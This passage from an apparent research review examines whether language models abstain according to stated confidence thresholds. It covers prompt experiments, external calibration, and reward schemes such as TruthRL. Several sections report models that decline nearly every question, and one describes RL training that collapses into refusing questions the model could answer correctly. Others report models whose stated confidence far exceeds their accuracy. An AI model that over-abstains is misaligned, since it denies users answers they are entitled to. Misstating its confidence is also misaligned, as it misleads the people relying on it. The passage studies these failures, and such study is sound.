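Evaluators can check whether a model's decisions are consistent across thresholds, even though they can't observe its probability of being correct. If a model declines a question at t = 0.5, it should also decline that question at 0.75 and 0.9, because a probability below 50% is below those thresholds too. Moon asked every question at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. Without the extra line, models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40.1%. Some of the reversals could be noise, and stating a threshold might change how confident a model is.

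With the line, the checkpoints broke the pattern on at most 7.6% of questions. This is only weak evidence in their favor, because a model that declines every question is never inconsistent. The final version of OLMo 3 declined almost every question, which would be correct if it gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right.

Moon then showed each model a question, its own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model that follows the rule gives this answer at a threshold of t = 0.5 and withholds it at t = 0.9. For probabilities between the two thresholds, Moon measured how much more often models answered at 0.5 than at 0.9, then subtracted the same difference for probabilities such as 20% and 95%, where both thresholds call for the same decision. The 12 checkpoints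 averaged 0.037, where 1 would be perfect compliance and 0 would mean ignoring the threshold.

A model that changes its decisions gradually also scores well below 1, but in Moon's example it scores about 0.22, far above 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only an abstract quiz problem. Having their own answer in the prompt apparently made some models less likely to apply the rule. Qwen3-14B did much better on the probe, scoring 0.46, yet raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its own abstentions by only 3.4 points.

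### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have a program, rather than the model, decide whether to abstain. In Moon's version, the program gets an answer from the model, asks it in a new conversation whether that answer is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True". Models are often overconfident, so the program adjusts this probability using questions with known answers. If only 60% of answers with a probability of 0.9 were correct, 0.9 becomes 0.6. The program shows the answer only if the adjusted probability is above t.

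This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers. With conversions based on the same mix of questions, the program answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The models with the extra line answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. At t = 0.5, where always abstaining scores 0.5, the program averaged 0.592 and the models with the line averaged 0.525. At 0.75, the two methods' scores were too close to separate.

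The method worked poorly when the questions changed. With conversions learned on TriviaQA, the program answered 29% of the PopQA questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. An answer with the same raw value is presumably less likely to be correct when the question is obscure than when it is common trivia. With conversions learned on PopQA, the program abstained too often on TriviaQA but still beat the extra line at t = 0.5. A research agent could have the same problem if its developer calibrated it on large American companies and then used it on Halden.

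### Do larger models respond more?

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose. On a similar set of questions, Moon's four final checkpoints did not abstain detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. Model size may not fully explain the difference. In three families the larger model did better on Moon's probe, but the two 32-billion-parameter models in the study hardly changed their own abstention rates with the threshold, and several commercial models have also failed to adjust to it.

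Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the penalty for a wrong answer. They raised the penalty in stages up to 100 points, where a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The abstention rate barely changed on any of the three question sets, which included a sample from Humanity's Last Exam. Also telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

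Each model also stated its confidence, so Wang and colleagues could calculate whether it should have answered or abstained. The results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest two failures. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, but it answered even when its confidence was too low to justify the risk. At penalties of 10 or more, 81% of its decisions contradicted the rule applied to its stated confidence. Qwen3-Next-Thinking stated an average confidence of 94%, but only about 12% of its answers were correct. A model that overconfident will keep answering even if it follows the rule.

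Applying the threshold to the stated confidence afterwards improved all ten models' scores. But at penalties of 10 or more, none scored above zero, so always abstaining would still have beaten them.

GPT-4o responded more clearly in an experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and told the model to choose a fifth, "seek the advice of an oracle", if its confidence was below a stated threshold. The model abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not at the rate the threshold called for. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should have answered every question at that threshold.

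The prompt's wording again affected abstention. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. This was reasonable because they were studying how confidence affects abstention, but it means the experiment can't show how Gemma responds to an ordinary instruction.

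In an earlier phase, the prompt urged caution but stated no threshold, and GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. If it gave the same answers to the rest in both conditions, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right.

These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of model size. Kalai and colleagues stated a probability threshold, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty, from which the model had to work out the threshold. Wang and colleagues also asked for the model's "best answer", which may encourage guessing, and their exam questions were much harder than Moon's trivia. Testing a frontier model on Moon's prompts, with and without the extra line, would be a cleaner comparison.

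### Paying for abstention and checking what it prevents

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) required the model to give a best guess after each abstention. They could then count how many abstentions had prevented an error and how many had withheld a correct answer.

When simply instructed to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Llama 3 8B declined 99.8% of PopQA questions, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%. The I-CALM prompt instead includes a request for a confidence score, payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, Llama answered 45% of the questions, withholding 69% of the answers that would have been wrong and keeping 81% of those that were right.

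To see which payoffs mattered, Zong and colleagues made them extreme for GPT-5 mini, using the prompt without the principles.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

The fourth column follows from the payoffs. Multiplying the penalty by 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when almost certain, but its behaviour barely changed. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but the model still gave two-thirds of its correct answers, even though abstaining then earned more than an answer that was certain to be right. The model seems to have treated the payoffs as a hint about what behaviour the user wanted, without calculating which reply would score best.

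### Training with three rewards

Training can directly change how often a model abstains. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many replies and a program adjusts it to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, nothing in this process preserves abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included unknown answers, false premises and underspecified questions. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. Making models larger did little to improve abstention.

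*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each training question, the model writes a group of replies. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, then makes replies with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

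Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If both earn −1, both equal the group's average, so training favors neither. With the three rewards, they earn −1 and 0, the average is −0.5, and the abstention becomes more likely. More generally, the average is below zero when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and above zero when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. Because an abstention earns 0, training makes it more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers therefore sets the threshold for abstaining at 50% accuracy on the questions the model answers.

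The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two rewards (1 and −1) | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three rewards | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the two-reward version, the model trained on three rewards gave 7.8 points fewer correct answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about a quarter of a point. It also answered more questions correctly than the original model, so its lower error rate didn't come only from refusing more. Results were weaker on difficult multi-step questions without documents, where a similarly trained Qwen2.5 7B abstained 91% of the time and still gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

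TruthRL's models received their documents and did not have to search. Search-R1, a small searching agent, was trained with a reward for correct answers alone and almost never abstained. The contrast suggests that the reward affects abstention, but a fair test would train the same searching agent once with TruthRL's reward and once with Search-R1's.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) propose Reinforced Hesitation, which lets the developer choose the penalty for a wrong answer. They suggest 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. According to Moon, models trained for one penalty each did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside, but a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it.

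Moon had similar trouble training OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds. After training at two thresholds, the model answered 17% of questions at t = 0.3 and 31% at t = 0.5, although it should answer fewer at the stricter threshold. With examples at four thresholds, it answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But this learned caution disappeared when the prompt asked for a reply of only a few words, and the model answered 93% of questions at 0.75.

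### How training can end in constant abstention

Penalizing wrong answers can also train a model to stop answering questions it would get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a model that first chooses whether to answer. When most training questions are hard, so that answering everything loses points on average, the model learns to abstain on the hard ones. This also makes it less likely to answer easy ones, because the same parts of the model handle both.

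Eventually the model answers so rarely that training has almost no answers to learn from. If p is the probability of answering, the force pushing the model back toward answering is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.0001 when p is 0.01%. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull contains the same factor, so it fades at the same time. Meanwhile the average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, which looks to the developer like steady improvement.

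The researchers produced this collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When required to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but began answering again after roughly 6,000 more.

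The way TruthRL compares replies can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and the eighth is wrong. After dividing by the standard deviation, the wrong answer gets a value of about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold for answering to 50%.

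TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so this second problem couldn't change its threshold. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because its training questions were easier or came with helpful documents. That is plausible, but they didn't rerun TruthRL on harder questions to check.

The proposed remedy is to train the model to answer every question and report how likely its answer is to be correct. Developers apply the confidence threshold for abstaining only when people use the model. The training score rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence estimates. If it rewarded only the estimates, a model that is right 30% of the time could score better by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence estimates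 came from a small program reading the model's internal state, so the result may not hold for confidence stated in words.

### Training the model or selecting its answers

Other research suggests that models don't use all the information they have about what they can't answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally registered that some problems were unsolvable but didn't say so. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models' internal signals distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones on average. A small classifier using those signals decided correctly whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and produced fewer false abstentions.

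*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares training Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning to answer or abstain with training a separate selector to judge the original model's answers. The table shows results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Always abstaining scores 0.

| Method | Score | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered |
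|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four versions | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Original model's own judgement, calibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector showed more answers than the calibrated judgement and got fewer of them wrong, so it was better at telling good answers from bad ones. Terven and colleagues call the reinforcement learning results inconclusive because the differences between the four versions varied from run to run. But all four scored far better than the original model with a threshold in its prompt, mostly by answering far fewer questions. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by only about two points, whether or not the training reward had depended on the threshold.

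None of the methods did well on a second dataset, NQ-Open. The selector scored −0.012 there, which was better than the calibrated judgement's −0.031 but worse than always abstaining. Like Moon's external threshold, the selector had been calibrated on TriviaQA.

### Reading an abstention rate

If a line in the prompt made an agent abstain on 91% of cells at random, its abstention recall would also be about 91%. As with LatWeave, only the false abstention rate would show that the agent hadn't picked out the unanswerable cells.

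DEEPWEB-BENCH's prompt lists "not available" as a permitted entry, so some abstentions may occur because the prompt offers that option. Removing the phrase from the prompt for a sample of cells would show how many. The phrase is still worth keeping in the main test because an agent needs to know how to report a missing figure, but evaluators shouldn't compare DEEPWEB-BENCH's abstention rate with that of a benchmark whose prompt doesn't mention abstaining.

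The measured abstention rate also depends on how the grader defines abstention. Without the extra line, Moon's checkpoints explicitly abstained in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies. A language-model grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions because of what they said later or failed to say. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a simple search of the first sentence counted 1%. An agent that writes three paragraphs about Halden's accounting without giving a figure could therefore be scored as abstaining on one benchmark and as wrong on another.
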